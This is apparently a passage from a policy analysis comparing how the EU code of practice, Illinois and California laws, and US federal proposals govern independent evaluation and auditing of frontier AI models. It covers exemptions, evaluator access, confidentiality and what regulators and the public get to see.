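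Under the code's Safety and Security chapter, a company must assess at least four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Before the company puts a model on the market, independent outside evaluators must also test it for these risks, unless one of two exemptions applies.

The first exemption covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the code came out, or have gone through the code's full assessment. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

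- the company foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm in question
- it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from small gains that don't materially raise the risk
- no known difference in its design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards would materially raise the risk

The company applies these conditions to each risk separately. If a new model matches its predecessor at virology but beats it at hacking, the company could skip outside tests of biological weapons risk but not of cyberattack risk. A new flagship model will usually beat the old one at something, so the exemption is most useful for smaller, cheaper models.

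The condition about known differences is the weakest of the three, because a company that knows of no problem could skip the outside tests that might reveal one.

The other exemption is for a company that can't find qualified evaluators. It must start looking early, for instance with a public call that stays open for 20 business days. If nobody suitable comes forward, it must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The exemption is reasonable while so few organisations can do the work, though a company might also fail to find evaluators because it offered poor terms.

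The code requires companies to give evaluators adequate access, information, time and computing power, and bars companies from storing or analysing the evaluators' test runs without permission. It gives at least 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most evaluations. METR had half that long with Claude Opus 5.5. Because the figure is only an example, a shorter window isn't automatically a breach.

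Evaluators must also have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company. The code doesn't define how much money creates dependence. Presumably an evaluator could get 2% of its income from one developer but not 80%, and many specialist firms may fall somewhere between.

### What the regulator sees and what the public sees

The company describes its assessment in a Model Report, which it sends to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. On outside work, the report must include:

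- any available reports by the outside evaluators and by independent security reviewers
- whether and how the evaluators' input affected the decision to go ahead
- what access and resources the evaluators had
- why the company chose them or, if it used none, why an exemption applied

The company can't redact the Model Report unless national security law requires it. It can have the evaluators tell the AI Office directly what access they had. An evaluator that had only three days, as Apollo did with GPT-6 Astra, could then explain what it had no time to test.

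Two provisions weaken this requirement. The company has to attach outside reports only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, and contracts like OpenAI's make almost everything a tester learns confidential. A company could usually waive an obligation owed to itself, but the code doesn't clearly require it to. The company may also deliver the full Model Report up to 15 business days late if it is acting in good faith and sends an interim version at once. The interim version must explain how outside input affected the decision but needn't include the evaluators' reports, so the regulator might not see them until three weeks after the launch.

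The public is entitled to much less. A company has to publish a summary of its Model Report only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it can leave out sensitive commercial information. The summary must describe the results and safeguards at a high level. This duty doesn't require the company to publish an outside report or mention that one exists. If an evaluator wrote 60 critical pages, the company could give them to the AI Office, publish a short summary that never refers to them, and apparently still follow the code. California law entitles the public to slightly more on this point.

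Evaluators can publish the findings themselves, and the code protects some of those who do. After release, a company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable public version, to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, and to both versions' chains of thought where available. This duty, too, has an exemption for similarly safe models. If the evaluators follow certain rules, such as not misusing personal data, the company can't retaliate against them for publishing. It also can't delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings, unless it has an exceptional reason, for example that publication would materially increase the risk.

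OpenAI's published contract terms include no deadline of this kind. But this deadline is tied to access to released models, so it may not help an evaluator who found a problem in an earlier checkpoint, and it comes too late to affect the launch.

The code also requires the Model Report to state the foreseeable conditions under which the company's safety argument would no longer hold. For its most capable models, the company must normally update the report at least every six months. The code does not require anyone outside the company to sign a conclusion about the report or its updates.

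### The signed audit in Illinois

Illinois is the first state to require an outside audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that California and New York have no equivalent duty. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 7 July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year from January 2028 to audit their compliance with its main section. That section requires developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to issue transparency reports like California's, and it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

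Because of that ban, an audit of procedures could become partly an audit of safety claims. An Illinois auditor who found a sentence like the one in Anthropic's August risk report that hid how close the speed-up was to a factor of 2 would have to consider whether it was materially misleading. The auditor might well clear it, since the law excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. An accountant attesting to the same sentence would have to decide whether it was correct, even if the company sincerely believed it.

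The auditor's report must contain:

- whether the developer has substantially complied
- any material deviations, with an explanation and recommendations
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls
- the audit's methods and the kinds of information reviewed
- the people involved, any conflicts of interest, and how the auditor manages them
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results

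This rule comes closest to requiring a formal opinion. It doesn't prescribe the accountants' standard forms, such as a qualified or adverse opinion, but auditors may adopt them anyway because it requires audits to be consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards". "Substantially complied" is a looser test than accountants like, but the duty to describe every material deviation mostly makes up for that.

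The audit won't show whether the safety framework is good, because a developer that wrote an undemanding framework and followed it carefully could get an excellent report.

The auditor also has less control over the published text than in financial reporting. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. It may redact text to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. The auditor has no stated right to object in public, whereas METR has that right under its newer terms with Anthropic.

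The state's emergency management agency and attorney general receive the redacted copy too. They can ask for access to the report, but the law still lets the developer keep its redactions. Another clause exempts any unredacted audit report they hold from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators evidently expected them to obtain one sometimes. The auditor gets unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. But the developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying, which could make it hard to keep the records another auditor would need to check the work.

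In Illinois, the client chooses and pays the auditor, as under Gujarat's old system. The state bars payment that depends on the audit's result, and neither side may hold a financial interest in the other, but the auditor can still hope to be rehired the next year.

A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An AAL-2 audit could easily cost as much as the first fine, so the fine alone gives a company little reason to pay for a thorough audit. The company would probably worry more about a published report describing material failures.

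### Optional audits in California

California has since regulated AI auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in AI risk. These organisations must report each year to the agency and the legislature on their methods and funding, but they need not report what they found at particular companies.

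The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A test of what a model can do, like most of METR's, probably wouldn't count as such an audit. The auditor gives the company a report with a signed and dated statement that the audit followed the law's rules. In Illinois, the lead auditor certifies the results instead.

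A developer in California can still evaluate its own AI systems without hiring an independent auditor, despite the CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The article quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, as saying, "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework". A developer's main incentive to hire an auditor is legal, because if someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, a court can treat an audit done to a recognised standard as relevant, though not conclusive.

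On 18 September, California Governor Newsom ordered officials to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). The order also raises the possibility of placing verification organisations on site at leading AI companies.

### The federal framework and the bills in Congress

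The federal government has relied on access it describes as voluntary. An executive order in June 2026 called for a framework that would let the government examine top models up to 30 days before release, but disclaimed any licensing requirement. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

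*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026) reported that officials wouldn't release information about how the framework works. Government testers may have more influence over a launch than any private evaluator, yet the public knows less about the terms they work under than about METR's.

Congress had three major proposals before it in early December, and Transformer compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how much they would demand:

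- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Any of these would give evaluations consequences they now mostly lack. For example, a regulator with the power to withhold approval could have insisted on more time for Apollo's tests of Claude Opus 4.6. Evaluators placed inside a company by law would also depend less on its goodwill than METR's six staff do at Anthropic. But a regulator can block a model based on a confidential test, so stronger powers alone wouldn't make more findings public.

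None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so Illinois's audit requirement would still apply. Illinois would let developers comply through a federal regime instead, provided that regime's audits were at least roughly as strict.

### The rules compared

| Rule | Who must see the outside report | Who must publish it | Must anyone sign a conclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Nobody, though the developer must disclose how far evaluators were involved | Nobody | No |
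| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Nobody, with the same disclosure as in California | Nobody | No |
| EU code of practice, for companies that follow it | The AI Office, if a report is available and confidentiality allows | Nobody, though evaluators may publish | No |
| Illinois audit, from January 2028 | The state emergency agency and the attorney general, in redacted form | The developer, as a summary and a redacted copy | Yes, the lead auditor certifies the results |
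| California's SB 813 and AB 1405, when a company chooses a covered audit | The audited company | Nobody | Only that the audit followed the law's rules, from 2029 |
| US voluntary framework | No public requirement | No public requirement | No public requirement |
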